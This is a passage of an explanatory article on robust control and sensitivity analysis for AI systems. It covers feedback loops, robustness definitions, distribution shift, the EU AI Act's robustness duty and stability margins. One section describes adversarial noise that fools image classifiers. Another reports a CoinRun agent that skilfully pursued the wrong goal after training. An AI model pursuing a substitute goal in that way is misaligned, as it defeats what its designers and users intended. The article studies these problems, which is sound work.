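# Robust control and sensitivity analysis for AI systems under changing conditions

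## Feedback loops, models and model error

Robust control and sensitivity analysis are methods for working with inexact models. Robust control is a branch of control engineering, the design of automatic regulators for aircraft, chemical processes, robots and power grids. Engineers use it to determine how far a real system can depart from their model before the system fails. Statisticians and people who build computer simulations developed sensitivity analysis to find which of a model's inputs account for most of the variation in its results. Researchers now apply both to systems that contain neural networks, because good results in training don't reliably predict how these networks will behave when conditions change. Most of the vocabulary comes from feedback loops, such as a car's cruise control.

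### A car under cruise control

In cruise control, the driver sets a speed, say 100 km/h. A sensor reads the actual speed, and a computer compares the two and adjusts the throttle. Control engineers call the system being controlled, here the car, the *plant*. The rule that turns readings into throttle settings is the *controller*, or in machine learning the *policy*, and the speed reading is the *measurement*. A *disturbance* is an outside influence that pushes the plant off course; for cruise control it is mainly the changing slope of the road (Murray and Åström, 2019, *Cruise control*). Plant and controller together form a *closed loop*, because the throttle changes the speed and the speed changes the throttle. Fixing the throttle in one position would be open-loop control, which might hold 100 km/h on flat road but would let the car slow down on every hill.

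The closed loop can handle changes in the car's mass as well as hills. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) simulated a car speeding up from 25 to 30 metres per second. The car reached the new speed within about five seconds at every mass they tried between 1,000 and 3,000 kg, so the designer did not need to know its mass. Their controller sets the throttle from the present error plus the error accumulated over time. While any error remains, the accumulated part keeps changing the throttle, so the car can settle only at the set speed.

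### Why feedback reduces the effect of model error

The arithmetic is simplest for an amplifier, which is also where engineers first used the effect deliberately and on a large scale. Long-distance telephone lines in the 1920s needed amplifiers at intervals because the signal faded along the way. Kline recounts in *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier* that the gain of those amplifiers (the factor by which they multiplied the signal) drifted with supply voltage, temperature and the age of the vacuum tubes. Harold Black, a young engineer at Bell Labs, had spent years trying to fix the problem. In August 1927, on the ferry to work, he wrote on a page of his newspaper that he could build an amplifier with far too much gain and then subtract part of its output from its input.

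Suppose the amplifier multiplies whatever enters it by A, and a side circuit returns one tenth of the output to be subtracted from the incoming signal. With r coming in and y going out,

y = A(r − 0.1y), and therefore y/r = A/(1 + 0.1A).

For A = 1,000, the closed-loop gain is 9.90. If the tubes age and A falls by half to 500, the closed-loop gain falls by only about 1 percent, to 9.80. In general, the percentage change in closed-loop gain is the percentage change in A divided by 1 + 0.1A, where A is the new value (here, 50 percent divided by 51). When 0.1A is much larger than 1, the closed-loop gain is close to 10 whatever the exact value of A, so the designer needs to know little about A except that it is large.

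Black (1934) reported in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* that raising the supply voltage from 240 to 260 volts changed the gain of a comparable conventional amplifier, one without feedback, by about 0.7 decibels, or 8 percent in signal voltage. With feedback, the change was under 0.01 decibels, or roughly 0.1 percent. A field trial at Morristown, New Jersey, used seventy of the new amplifiers in series. Decibels add up along a line, so if all seventy drifted together, conventional amplifiers would have changed the signal by 49 decibels, a factor of about 280, and Black's by less than 0.7 decibels.

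Feedback reduces the amplifier's gain from 1,000 to about 10. It also gives almost no protection against errors in the feedback path itself, as Black pointed out. If the returned fraction drifts from 0.1 to 0.11, the closed-loop gain drops from 9.90 to 9.01, so a 10 percent error in the path changes the result by 9 percent. Black could accept this because his feedback path was a passive network, far steadier than the tubes. In a car with cruise control, the speed sensor is in the feedback path. If it reads 10 percent high, cruise control set to 100 km/h will hold the car steadily at 91 km/h.

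The same algebra applies to the car. A simpler controller than Åström and Murray's sets the throttle in proportion to the present error alone. With this controller, the car settles on level ground at the set speed times K/(B + K), according to a formula in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Here B measures drag, and K is the controller's gain times the engine's force per unit of throttle. If K is fifty times B, a car set to 100 km/h settles at 98. If the engine then loses half its force, the car settles at 96. The car's mass affects only how long it takes to reach its final speed.

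### How feedback makes a system unstable

Delay limits how much gain a controller can use to improve accuracy. Suppose that once a second the controller changes the car's speed by 1.2 times the error it reads, and that the car has been running 10 km/h too slow. With up-to-date readings, the first correction adds 12 km/h and leaves the car 2 km/h too fast. The second leaves it 0.4 km/h too slow, and the error soon becomes negligible.

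If each reading is instead one second old, the controller still starts by adding 12 km/h. A second later it is still using the reading of 10 km/h too slow, so it adds another 12, which leaves the car 14 km/h too fast. The corrections for that are also out of date by the time they take effect, and the car swings to 19 km/h too slow, then to 26 km/h too fast. The one-second delay alone makes a loop that settled in three seconds oscillate more and more widely.

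A loop has *stability* if small disturbances stay small or die out, and this loop is no longer stable. A late correction can arrive after the error has changed sign and push the speed further from its target. If the controller corrected by half the error instead of 1.2 times the error, the car with the stale readings would overshoot by 2.5 km/h and then settle. Too strong a correction can make the loop unstable even when the readings are fresh, because changing the speed by more than twice the error creates a larger error than the one it removes. Åström and Murray give an everyday example of this kind of runaway in a sound loop, the howl of a microphone with the volume too high.

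Engineers encountered the problem long before they had a theory for it. According to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*, nineteenth-century steam-engine governors were prone to "hunting", a persistent swing in speed. In 1840 George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, showed mathematically that a feedback device for keeping a telescope on a star could become unstable, and in 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out stability conditions for governors. Black's amplifiers "sang" (broke into oscillation), and he adopted a design rule to prevent it. His colleague Harry Nyquist thought the rule was too strict. Control engineers now call such a rule *conservative*, meaning that it rejects designs that would have worked. Nyquist's criterion, published in 1932, distinguishes exactly between stable and unstable amplifiers, and an engineer can apply it to measurements of the loop without a mathematical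 model.

### The nominal model and two questions

To choose a controller's strength, a designer usually needs a description of the plant, called the *nominal model*. For the cruise control, it might describe a 1,500 kg car with drag proportional to speed and an engine that responds at once. Each of these assumptions is wrong to some degree, because the car carries passengers, drag rises faster than speed, and the engine takes a moment to respond. A course at Lund University lists the usual gaps between models and plants: fast dynamics that the model omits, imperfect measurements, nonlinear behaviour, poorly described components, and parameters that vary. More detail narrows the gap but does not close it. *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals* (Parrilo, 2019) therefore recommends modelling the system and the uncertainty about it at the same time. *Multivariable Robust Control* (Schuster, 2023)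 defines a control system as robust if it is insensitive to differences between the actual system and the model used to design it.

The car and the amplifier show that some such differences matter much more than others. Åström and Murray's loop tolerated a threefold change in mass, while one second of unmodelled delay ruined the loop with the strong controller. These examples raise two questions, and most of the rest of the subject is an attempt to answer them for harder systems.

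One question is how far the system can depart from the nominal model and remain stable. The car that corrects half the error using stale readings will settle as long as the correction is smaller than the full error. An engine twice as responsive as the model assumes would bring it to that limit, where it oscillates forever. Robust control generalises this calculation. The designer specifies the possible departures as an *uncertainty set* and tries to prove that the loop is stable for every member of it. The distance to the limit of stability is called a *margin*.

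Engineers also need to know which departures from the model matter most. In the amplifier, halving A changes the closed-loop gain by 1 percent, while a 10 percent error in the feedback fraction changes it by 9 percent, so an engineer with money for one better part should spend it on the feedback network. This is easy to see with two quantities and a formula, but not with forty uncertain inputs and a simulation that takes an hour to run. Sensitivity analysis provides procedures for identifying the most important inputs in such cases.

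### Two short histories

Black, Nyquist and their colleague Hendrik Bode routinely designed for robustness, but the next generation of theorists largely did not. From about 1960 they worked on optimal control, which computes the controller with the lowest average cost on the assumption that the model is accurate. George Zames suggested in 1966 that "only coarse information about a system" might be enough to judge its behaviour, but this had little effect at the time. Problems with optimal control became apparent around 1975, according to Safonov and Fan's *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (1997). In one design study, an optimal controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas, and a study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also gave disappointing results. Optimal controllers had generous guaranteed tolerances when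 they measured the complete state of the system being controlled, but John Doyle showed in 1978 that these tolerances can shrink to almost nothing when the controller has to estimate part of that state from noisy measurements. In 1981 Zames proposed measuring model error and the effect of disturbances on a common scale, the largest amplification at any frequency, and much of the robust control of the following decade grew from this. In *Robust and optimal control* (1996), Doyle described the dispute as largely over, with optimal methods now part of robust control, and remarked that robustness "has always been the point of feedback". The methods are still in use, and NASA's workshop course *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025) teaches tests of robust stability that descend from Zames's work of the 1960s.

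Sensitivity analysis has a separate history. Modellers had long varied one input at a time while holding the others at their usual values, which misses effects that occur only when two inputs change together. In 1991 the statistician Max Morris published a method for models with many inputs that takes relatively little computation. It repeats the one-at-a-time steps from many different starting points to identify the inputs that hardly matter. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' had published a more thorough method in 1990, which appeared in English in 1993 and takes more computation. It divides the variance of a model's result into shares due to each input and each combination of inputs, and each share is called a *sensitivity index*. Both methods can be used on a neural network because the analyst only has to run the model, often thousands of times, and doesn't need the equations inside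 it.

### Where learned components sit

Alice, the driverless van that the California Institute of Technology entered in the 2005 desert race and the 2007 city race, is a useful example of how a larger system is organized. Åström and Murray describe how cameras and laser scanners supplied data for a map of the terrain, a planner used the map to choose a path, and a controller steered the van along it. A learned component can now do any of these jobs, and model error enters differently in each.

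A neural network can itself be the controller. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and reward, produces such controllers. *Feedback Control Perspectives on Learning* (Shamma, 2020) treats the learning agent and its environment as an ordinary feedback loop. If the training takes place in a simulator, the simulator is the nominal model, and its errors are like a wrong mass or a missing delay in the model of the car.

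Often the network handles perception by turning camera images into a measurement, such as the distance to the edge of the lane, and a conventional controller acts on that measurement. This puts the learned component in the feedback path, where Black's amplifier had its most stable parts. If the measured distance is biased, the loop will not correct the error, and the controller will keep the car at the wrong distance from the edge.

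A learned planner sits above the control loops and chooses the route, target speed or order of tasks for them to carry out. The loops compensate for much of the plant's variability, so the planner can set a speed of 100 km/h without accounting for the car's weight, but they will also carry out a bad plan. Control near the hardware still mostly uses older methods. According to a figure cited by Åström and Murray, PID controllers, which act on the present error, its accumulation and its rate of change, handled more than 95 percent of industrial control problems. Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on feedback and learning, argues that anyone who wants to push the limits of learned control systems has to understand the PID loops at their core.

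## What robustness means for software and for learned systems

Whether a cruise control is robust depends on which change it faces and what is required of it. It can tolerate a large change in the car's mass and still fail because of a short delay. With the proportional controller set to 100 km/h, the car settled at 98 km/h, or at 96 km/h once the engine had lost half its force. This controller withstands the weaker engine if the speed only has to settle, but not if the car must stay within 3 km/h of the set speed.

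A system is robust if it keeps a required property under a given set of departures from the conditions its designers assumed. A complete claim of robustness has the form "system S keeps property P under every departure in the set D". Calling a system "robust" without specifying P and D is almost meaningless, because nearly every system keeps some property under some changes and loses another under others. The definitions in use differ mainly in how precisely they specify P and D.

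### Invalid inputs and small errors

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), the field's international vocabulary, gives the standard definition of software robustness as the degree to which a system or component works correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". This wording goes back to at least 1990. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the aircraft software standard DO-178C similarly defines robustness as the extent to which software keeps operating correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. Engineers test for it with invalid values, failed input data and overflowing timers.

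Both definitions rely on a specification that covers abnormal cases. If a user enters 31 February in a booking form, "correct function" has a meaning only if someone has decided what the form should do with an impossible date.

Programs also receive valid inputs that are slightly wrong, such as a temperature reading that is off by a tenth of a degree. Around 2010 Swarat Chaudhuri and colleagues developed ways to prove that a program is *continuous*, meaning that small enough changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. A stricter property, robustness with constant K, requires that changing the input by at most ε never changes the output by more than Kε. Sorting a list of numbers has K = 1, because if every entry moves by at most ε, so does the number in each place of the sorted list. Finding the length of the shortest route through a network of n junctions has K = n − 1, because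 the route uses at most n − 1 roads and the length of each is off by at most ε. The choice of route is not continuous, because a tiny error can switch the program between two routes of almost equal length. The same navigation program can therefore be robust when P is "reports nearly the right distance" but not when P is "recommends the same roads".

### Unexpected events: a channel that loses messages

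Continuity deals with errors in numbers. Other departures are events the designers assumed would not happen, such as a lost message or a key pressed at the wrong moment. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) defines robustness to such events. It represents the environment E as a set of states with labelled arrows, or *transitions*, between them. The controller C permits or blocks actions. P is a *safety property*, a rule that something bad never happens. A deviation is a set of extra transitions added to E, and C is robust to it if P still holds in the enlarged environment.

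The robustness of C, written Δ, is the set of the largest deviations that C withstands. A deviation is largest if adding any other transition to it would break P. C also withstands any deviation contained in one of these largest deviations, because removing transitions from the environment cannot create a bad sequence of events.

A small example is a communication channel with two states, empty and full, and two actions, *send* and *deliver*. Normally *send* takes the channel from empty to full, and *deliver* takes it from full to empty. The controller is a simple protocol in which the sender may send at any time and the receiver accepts whatever arrives. P requires at least one *send* before the first delivery and between any two deliveries, so that nothing arrives twice or without being sent.

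Two states and two actions allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 transitions. Two are normal, and the designer may have overlooked the other six. Each deviation adds some subset of these six, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible deviations, including the one that adds nothing.

| Added transition | What happens | Does P still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| empty, *send*, empty | The channel loses the message | Yes |
| full, *send*, full | The sender sends too soon, and only one message survives | Yes |
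| full, *send*, empty | The sender sends too soon, and both messages vanish | Yes |
| full, *deliver*, full | The channel delivers the message but keeps a copy | No |
| empty, *deliver*, empty | The channel delivers something nobody sent | No |
| empty, *deliver*, full | The same, with another message left behind | No |

The three harmless transitions are also harmless together, so Δ has one member, the set of all three. Of the 64 deviations, the protocol withstands the eight that use only those transitions. It is robust to loss but not to repetition. In other systems Δ has several members, because two deviations may each be safe alone but unsafe together. In an example by Meira-Góes and colleagues, the property allows a certain action at most twice, the normal environment produces it once, and there are three maximal ways to allow it once more.

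The bare protocol never delivers a lost message, so a designer might have the sender repeat each message until an acknowledgement comes back. But if the acknowledgement is lost, the sender repeats a message that has already arrived, and the receiver accepts it twice. The alternating bit protocol prevents this by labelling successive messages 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The receiver discards any message with the same label as the last one it accepted. This protocol withstands loss and repetition as long as messages arrive in order. If an old copy labelled 0 arrives after a message labelled 1, the receiver mistakes it for a new message.

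In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026) analysed the alternating bit protocol and found it robust to faults including loss, duplication and corruption. The property they checked was that the labels of received messages must alternate. This is weaker than requiring that no message arrives twice, because if noise flips the label on a repeated copy, the receiver will accept the copy and the labels will still alternate.

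The same method identifies the flaw in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients fatal overdoses. In Meira-Góes and colleagues' model, E is the nurse's normal routine: choose X-ray or electron mode, press enter, wait for the "beam ready" message, and fire. P is the property that the machine fires an X-ray beam only when a component called the flattener is in place. An ordinary check shows that the Therac-25 satisfies P as long as the nurse follows the routine. The robustness calculation shows that P still holds if the nurse presses enter repeatedly, but can fail if the nurse selects electron mode by mistake and then chooses again, a sequence that Shih and colleagues link to the real accidents. Meira-Góes and colleagues also compared the Therac-25 with an earlier model, the Therac-20, by checking whether every deviation that one machine withstands lies within a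 deviation that the other withstands. The Therac-25 was strictly less robust, and fixing its software bug made the two equally robust.

The number of deviations grows too fast for this to work on large systems without help. Even a small manufacturing example from Shih and colleagues, in which a machine feeds a buffer with room for one part, has 2¹⁰¹ deviations. Most are physically impossible, such as the machine putting out parts without ever taking any in. Shih and colleagues therefore had a language model propose realistic faults from a description of the system, and a conventional program then checked every combination of them. For the alternating bit protocol, which has 2,048 conceivable transitions, GPT-5.2 proposed 16, and manual inspection found that ten were physically possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed 168, of which 60 were possible, and the check on that longer list had not finished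 after 24 hours.

The check is exact for the listed faults but covers no others. Only five transitions appeared on both lists, so GPT-5.2 missed at least 55 possible faults that Claude found. The result is a proof about D, but a language model guessed what D should contain.

### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Nobody can draw the surroundings of an X-ray classifier as a diagram of states, and its designers don't expect it to be right every time. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a definition that suits such systems. The *target* is whatever has to stay stable. The *modifier* is what changes, the *domain* is the range of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is how much movement in the target is acceptable. In symbols, the target T is robust if

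d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every m in the domain,

where Tₘ is the target after someone sets the modifier to m, d measures the difference, and α is the tolerance. Suppose the target is the share of COVID-19 cases that a model detects, the modifier is the make of X-ray machine, the domain is the five makes in use in a region, and the tolerance is two percentage points. If detection drops by three points on one of the five makes, the model is not robust, however well it does on the others.

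The target and tolerance give the property P, and the modifier and domain give the set D. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what".

The usual definition for AI systems does not specify D. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports that the international standards describe robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances". No useful classifier can meet this definition literally because, as Freiesleben and Grote point out, any model's performance drops under some conditions.

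Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves a similar result about individual inputs. A classifier labels an image robustly if it gives the same label to every realistic image within a fixed distance ε. The proof assumes that any realistic image can change gradually into any other while staying realistic. An image of a handwritten digit that the classifier labels "2" can then be connected to one it labels "3" by a series of realistic images, each less than ε from the next. If the classifier were robust on every image it labels "2", each image in the series would be labelled "2" because the one before it was, including the last, which is labelled "3". So the classifier is not robust on at least one image it labels "2". Under these assumptions, a behaviour can be robust everywhere only if the system shows it for every input or for none. Hornischer considers allowing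 ε to vary between inputs, finds that too weak, and regards a probabilistic definition as a promising start.

### Shifted data, adversarial inputs and changed dynamics

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Write X for the input and Y for the correct answer. The probability of seeing a given pair is P(X)P(Y | X), or equally P(Y)P(X | Y), and a shift can affect any of these factors. In a *covariate shift* the inputs change but their relation to the answer doesn't, as when a hospital starts to see older patients. In a *label shift* the answers become more or less common. The relation itself can also change, which many researchers call *concept shift*. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model that learned from COVID-19 symptoms in 2020. By late 2022 the virus had mutated, and a dry cough and loss of smell had become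 less typical. (They class this as a label shift, using the term more broadly.)

Under label shift, whether a model counts as robust can depend on which property is measured. Suppose a model detects 90 percent of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. If half the people in the test data are ill, the model classifies 92.5 percent of them correctly, and 95 percent of those it flags are ill. If only one person in twenty is ill, its accuracy rises to about 94.8 percent, but only 49 percent of the people it flags are ill. The model is robust if the goal is to maintain accuracy, but not if a clinic relies on it to send every flagged patient for an invasive follow-up.

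*Adversarial inputs* are inputs designed to cause a mistake. Freiesleben and Grote describe added noise, too faint for people to see, that makes a model classify harmless moles as malignant with high confidence. A test of ordinary noise typically measures how often the model errs, but a model fails an adversarial test if any input the attacker could make causes an error. A classifier can therefore be right on 99.9 percent of randomly altered copies of an image and still not be robust to an attacker who can choose alterations of the same size.

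*Changed dynamics* matter for systems that act, because their actions partly determine what they observe next. A classifier that reads a stack of X-rays has no such influence on which image comes next. If a robot's wheels slip more than they did in the simulator, its first readings may look normal, but it then moves less far than it did in training, and the error can carry it into situations that never arose there. A one-second delay had much the same effect on the cruise control, and the transitions that Meira-Góes and colleagues add to an environment are also changes in dynamics.

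The boundary is less clear when a model's predictions influence people. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model for estimating the risk of loan default that was fair across groups at first. After a few months it was assigning higher interest rates to marginalised groups, because more privileged applicants had learned how to game it. The predictions alter the data the model later receives, creating a feedback loop. Retraining on the new data, the usual remedy, starts the loop again.

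### Accuracy, generalisation, reliability and recovery

Accuracy measures how well a model performs in one set of conditions. A classifier that is 70 percent accurate in all conditions has more robust accuracy than one that falls from 95 to 85 percent when conditions change, although most users would prefer the second. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, since a model may get 80 percent right before and after a shift but make mistakes on different cases. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that the common practice of measuring robustness through accuracy has no theoretical justification.

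A model *generalises*, in the usual sense, if it does well on new examples from the same source as its training data. Freiesleben and Grote consider this necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because the source can change. *Robustness and Generalization* (2010) uses the word differently in its theorem that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". There, weak robustness means that average losses stay similar when fresh examples from the same source replace the training examples. The theorem does not contradict Freiesleben and Grote, because it does not cover changes in the source, such as a new hospital or a new camera.

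Reliability, in the narrow engineering sense, is the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions, so rare conditions have little effect on it. Robustness gives every member of D the same weight, so a controller that fails only in a once-in-thirty-years storm may be highly reliable but not robust to storms. Terminology varies, and ISO/IEC notes in its draft standard 24029-3 that in one of its quality models, robustness is a component of reliability.

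*Resilience* usually includes recovery after damage. One definition of robustness in SEBoK, a systems engineering reference work, is stricter and requires a system to withstand demands "without degradation or loss of functionality" (*Robustness (glossary)*). *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment* (Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini, 2023) distinguishes recovering from a disturbance from staying within limits throughout it. When a gust of wind blows a drone off course, its program is *adaptable* if the drone returns to its path within a set time, however far it strayed, and *reliable* (in yet another sense of that word) if the drone never strays beyond a set tolerance. Both are robustness claims, but with different properties P. Neither requires the program to alter itself, as an adaptive controller does when it re-estimates the weight of the car while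 driving.

### Idle systems, safe stops and wrong goals

A system can be robust with respect to a property and still do nothing useful, if the property is too weak. A protocol that never sends a message never delivers one twice, and a classifier that labels every scan healthy gives perfectly stable answers. In Meira-Góes and colleagues' framework, where the controller can block every action, a controller that blocks them all satisfies every safety property that held at the start, under every deviation. Adding a requirement that something useful happens, such as that every message eventually arrives, rules out these systems but makes the analysis harder. Only extra transitions can break a safety property, but lost transitions can break this requirement too, for example when a channel can no longer deliver anything.

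A delivery robot that stops when its camera fails keeps the property "hits nobody" but loses "delivers the parcel". Recital 75 of the European Union's AI Act, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, lists mechanisms for safely interrupting operation among the technical means of achieving robustness, so lawmakers evidently had the first property in mind. Designers often need both properties, with a wide D for safety and a narrower one for performance. Stopping also has to be safe where it happens. A robot can halt on a pavement, but an aircraft in flight needs some other fallback.

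A chatbot may answer the same question correctly on two occasions in different words. It fails a robustness test if the target is the exact text, but passes if the target is correctness. Freiesleben and Grote treat a model's individual predictions and its overall performance as separate targets, and a tester has to choose between them. Exact text is the right target if another program has to parse the reply. The tester also has to specify carefully which changes to the input to test. Hornischer suggests that for language models "similar" inputs can mean synonymous ones, so a test might reword the question and check that the answer keeps its meaning.

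An agent can also stay competent under a shift but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported a case in 2022 using CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

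In every training level, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal. Testing on new levels with the coin in its usual place would not have exposed the problem, because the agent would have done well on them and shown excellent generalisation in the ordinary sense. Whether the agent was robust to moving the coin depends on the property P, since it could still get through a level but no longer achieved the result its designers wanted.

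Shortcut learning in classifiers is closely related. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that might rely on clinicians' handwritten notes on the X-rays, which would be missing when the model is used. The classifier's error is then a wrong label, whereas an agent with the wrong goal can carry out a long series of well-chosen actions towards it, and its competence may make the outcome worse than if it had broken down. To catch this, a tester has to define P by the intended result and include in D some conditions in which pursuing the intended goal and pursuing its possible substitutes would lead to different results. That is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the substitutes.

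### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

The AI Act legally requires *high-risk* AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services, to be robust. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, especially those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Permitted means include backup and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers adversarial examples and poisoned training data.

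Providers must declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare a level of robustness. It gives no thresholds and describes the departures only by type, so a provider has to work out P and D for its own product. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

By late 2025, the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness, an overview of assessment methods for neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general-purpose standards will be enough, arguing that suitable tests depend on the use, the data and the type of model. A video filter for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it blocks some harmless videos, while a shop may accept false alarms from a system that catches most shoplifters. They propose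 general standards for shared terms and principles, along with specific standards for each field and a regularly updated collection of tests. More specific standards would leave providers fewer arbitrary choices, though someone would still have to decide which departures from expected conditions matter in each field.

The duty does not apply yet because the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in July 2026 through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

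## How much error a feedback loop can tolerate

For a feedback loop, the property P is usually stability, and the simplest set D contains loops that respond more strongly, more weakly or later than the nominal model predicts. Engineers can calculate exactly how large a departure a given loop will withstand, as well as limits that no linear controller can overcome.

### Sensitivity and its complement

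A signal that passes once around the loop, through controller, plant and sensor, comes back multiplied by the *loop gain*, L. In Black's amplifier L was 0.1A, or 100 when A was 1,000. In a loop that follows a reference r, the signal entering the controller is the error r − y, and the output y is L times that error. Solving for both gives

r − y = Sr and y = Tr, where S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L).

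S is the *sensitivity function*, the error with feedback as a fraction of the error without it. T is the *complementary sensitivity function*, the fraction of the reference that appears in the output. S and T always add up to 1. In the proportional cruise control that settled at 98 km/h, L was 50, which makes T 98 percent and S 2 percent.

S also gives the effect of errors in the model. Suppose the plant's gain changes by a small percentage while the controller stays the same, so that L changes by the same percentage. Since dT/dL = 1/(1 + L)²,

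(dT/T) / (dL/L) = (L/T) × 1/(1 + L)² = 1/(1 + L) = S.

S is therefore the percentage change in the closed loop's response for each 1 percent change in the plant. This ratio links the two fields' uses of "sensitivity", because a modeller calculates the same ratio to find how far a result moves when one input moves by 1 percent. It describes small changes around one set of values, whereas Sobol's sensitivity indices cover the whole range of the inputs. For large changes, the formula is still exact if S takes its value after the change, as in the rule for Black's amplifier.

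T is the corresponding figure for the feedback path, and it was 0.99 in Black's amplifier. Because S + T = 1, a loop that is insensitive to errors in its plant must be sensitive to errors in its sensor.

In most loops L depends on how fast the signal varies. A sine wave that enters a stable linear component comes out as a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different size and a shift in timing. A complex number can represent both changes. Its magnitude, |L|, is the ratio of the output's size to the input's, and its angle, the *phase*, is the timing shift, with 360° for a full cycle. S and T then have a separate value at each frequency ω, measured in radians per second (6.28 rad/s is one cycle per second).

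With a disturbance d at the plant's input and sensor noise n, the *Control Theory Tutorial* gives the error as

r − y = Sr − PSd + Tn,

where P is the plant's own gain. A small S suppresses disturbances and a small T keeps out sensor noise, but both cannot be small at the same frequency. Designers usually make S small at low frequencies, where most hills and changes of set speed lie, and T small at high frequencies, where noise and model error are worst. In between, both can be larger than 1. If L = −0.9, for example, then S = 10 and T = −9, and feedback makes the error ten times worse.

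### Gain margin and phase margin

At a frequency where L = −1, both S and T are infinite. A sine wave at that frequency comes back the same size but inverted, and the subtraction at the controller's input inverts it again, so the oscillation sustains itself with no external input. Margins measure how far a loop is from L = −1.

To find the *gain margin*, an engineer looks for the frequency at which a sine wave comes back half a cycle (180°) late. If |L| is 0.4 there, the loop gain can grow by a factor of 2.5 before the loop becomes unstable, so the gain margin is 2.5. To find the *phase margin*, the engineer looks for the frequency at which |L| = 1. If the lag there is 135°, it can grow by another 45° before the loop becomes unstable, so the phase margin is 45°. Åström and Murray give 2 to 5 as reasonable gain margins and 30° to 60° as reasonable phase margins. Seiler (2019), in *Robust Control*,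 calls these margins "safety factors for control".

The gain margin and phase margin each test a single kind of error, so a loop can have large margins of both kinds and still be fragile. Åström and Murray give an example with a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70° that oscillates badly. At one frequency its loop transfer function L comes within 0.27 of −1, and a small change in both gain and phase would bring it to −1. They call the shortest distance from L to −1 the *stability margin*. It equals 1 divided by the peak of |S|, where S is the sensitivity function, so here the peak is 3.7.

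A limit on the peak of |S| also guarantees minimum gain and phase margins. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) states that a peak of M ensures a gain margin of at least M/(M − 1) and a phase margin of at least 2 arcsin(1/(2M)). The usual limit in Seiler's lecture, M = 2, therefore ensures a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase margin of at least 29°. Good gain and phase margins do not guarantee a low peak, as the fragile loop shows. Even the stability margin covers errors at only one point in the loop, so separate errors in several components need a fuller description of the uncertainty set.

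### One loop in full: an integrator with a delay

Suppose a controller changes a car's speed at a rate of k times the error, and that each reading is τ seconds old. Measured from the set speed, the car's speed y follows

dy/dt = −k y(t − τ).

The plant here is an *integrator*, because the speed is the accumulated sum of all the corrections. An integrator divides the size of a sine wave by ω and delays it by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians. The old readings leave its size unchanged and add a lag of ωτ. Altogether,

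|L| = k/ω, and the lag is π/2 + ωτ.

|L| equals 1 at ω = k, where the lag is π/2 + kτ, so the phase margin is π/2 − kτ. The lag reaches half a cycle, π, at ω = π/(2τ), where |L| = 2kτ/π, so the gain margin is π/(2kτ). Both margins run out when kτ reaches π/2, or about 1.57.

At that limit, y = sin(kt) satisfies the equation, because the left side is k cos(kt) and the right side is −k sin(kt − π/2), which also equals k cos(kt). The car's speed swings above and below the set speed forever, and each full swing lasts four times the delay. Below the limit, no steady oscillation is possible, and every error dies out, as it does with no delay. Above the limit, the swings grow, and a longer delay only adds more growing oscillations. The loop is therefore stable exactly when kτ < π/2.

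The *Control Theory Tutorial* simulates this loop with k = 5 and delays of 0, 0.25 and 0.33 seconds. The limit is 0.314 seconds, so only the longest delay makes the loop unstable. With a 0.25-second delay, the loop is stable but barely usable. Its gain margin is 1.26, its phase margin is 18°, and it amplifies errors at about 6 rad/s nearly sixfold. If the designer can measure the delay τ, they can lower k to keep kτ at 0.5. This gives a gain margin of 3.1 and a phase margin of 61° for any delay, but corrections are slower when the delay is long.

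The car that corrected its speed only once a second, using readings one second old, became unstable at a gain of 1 instead of 1.57. Waiting between corrections acts roughly like another half second of delay, which lowers the estimated limit to 1.57/1.5, or about 1.05.

### Why less error at one frequency means more at another

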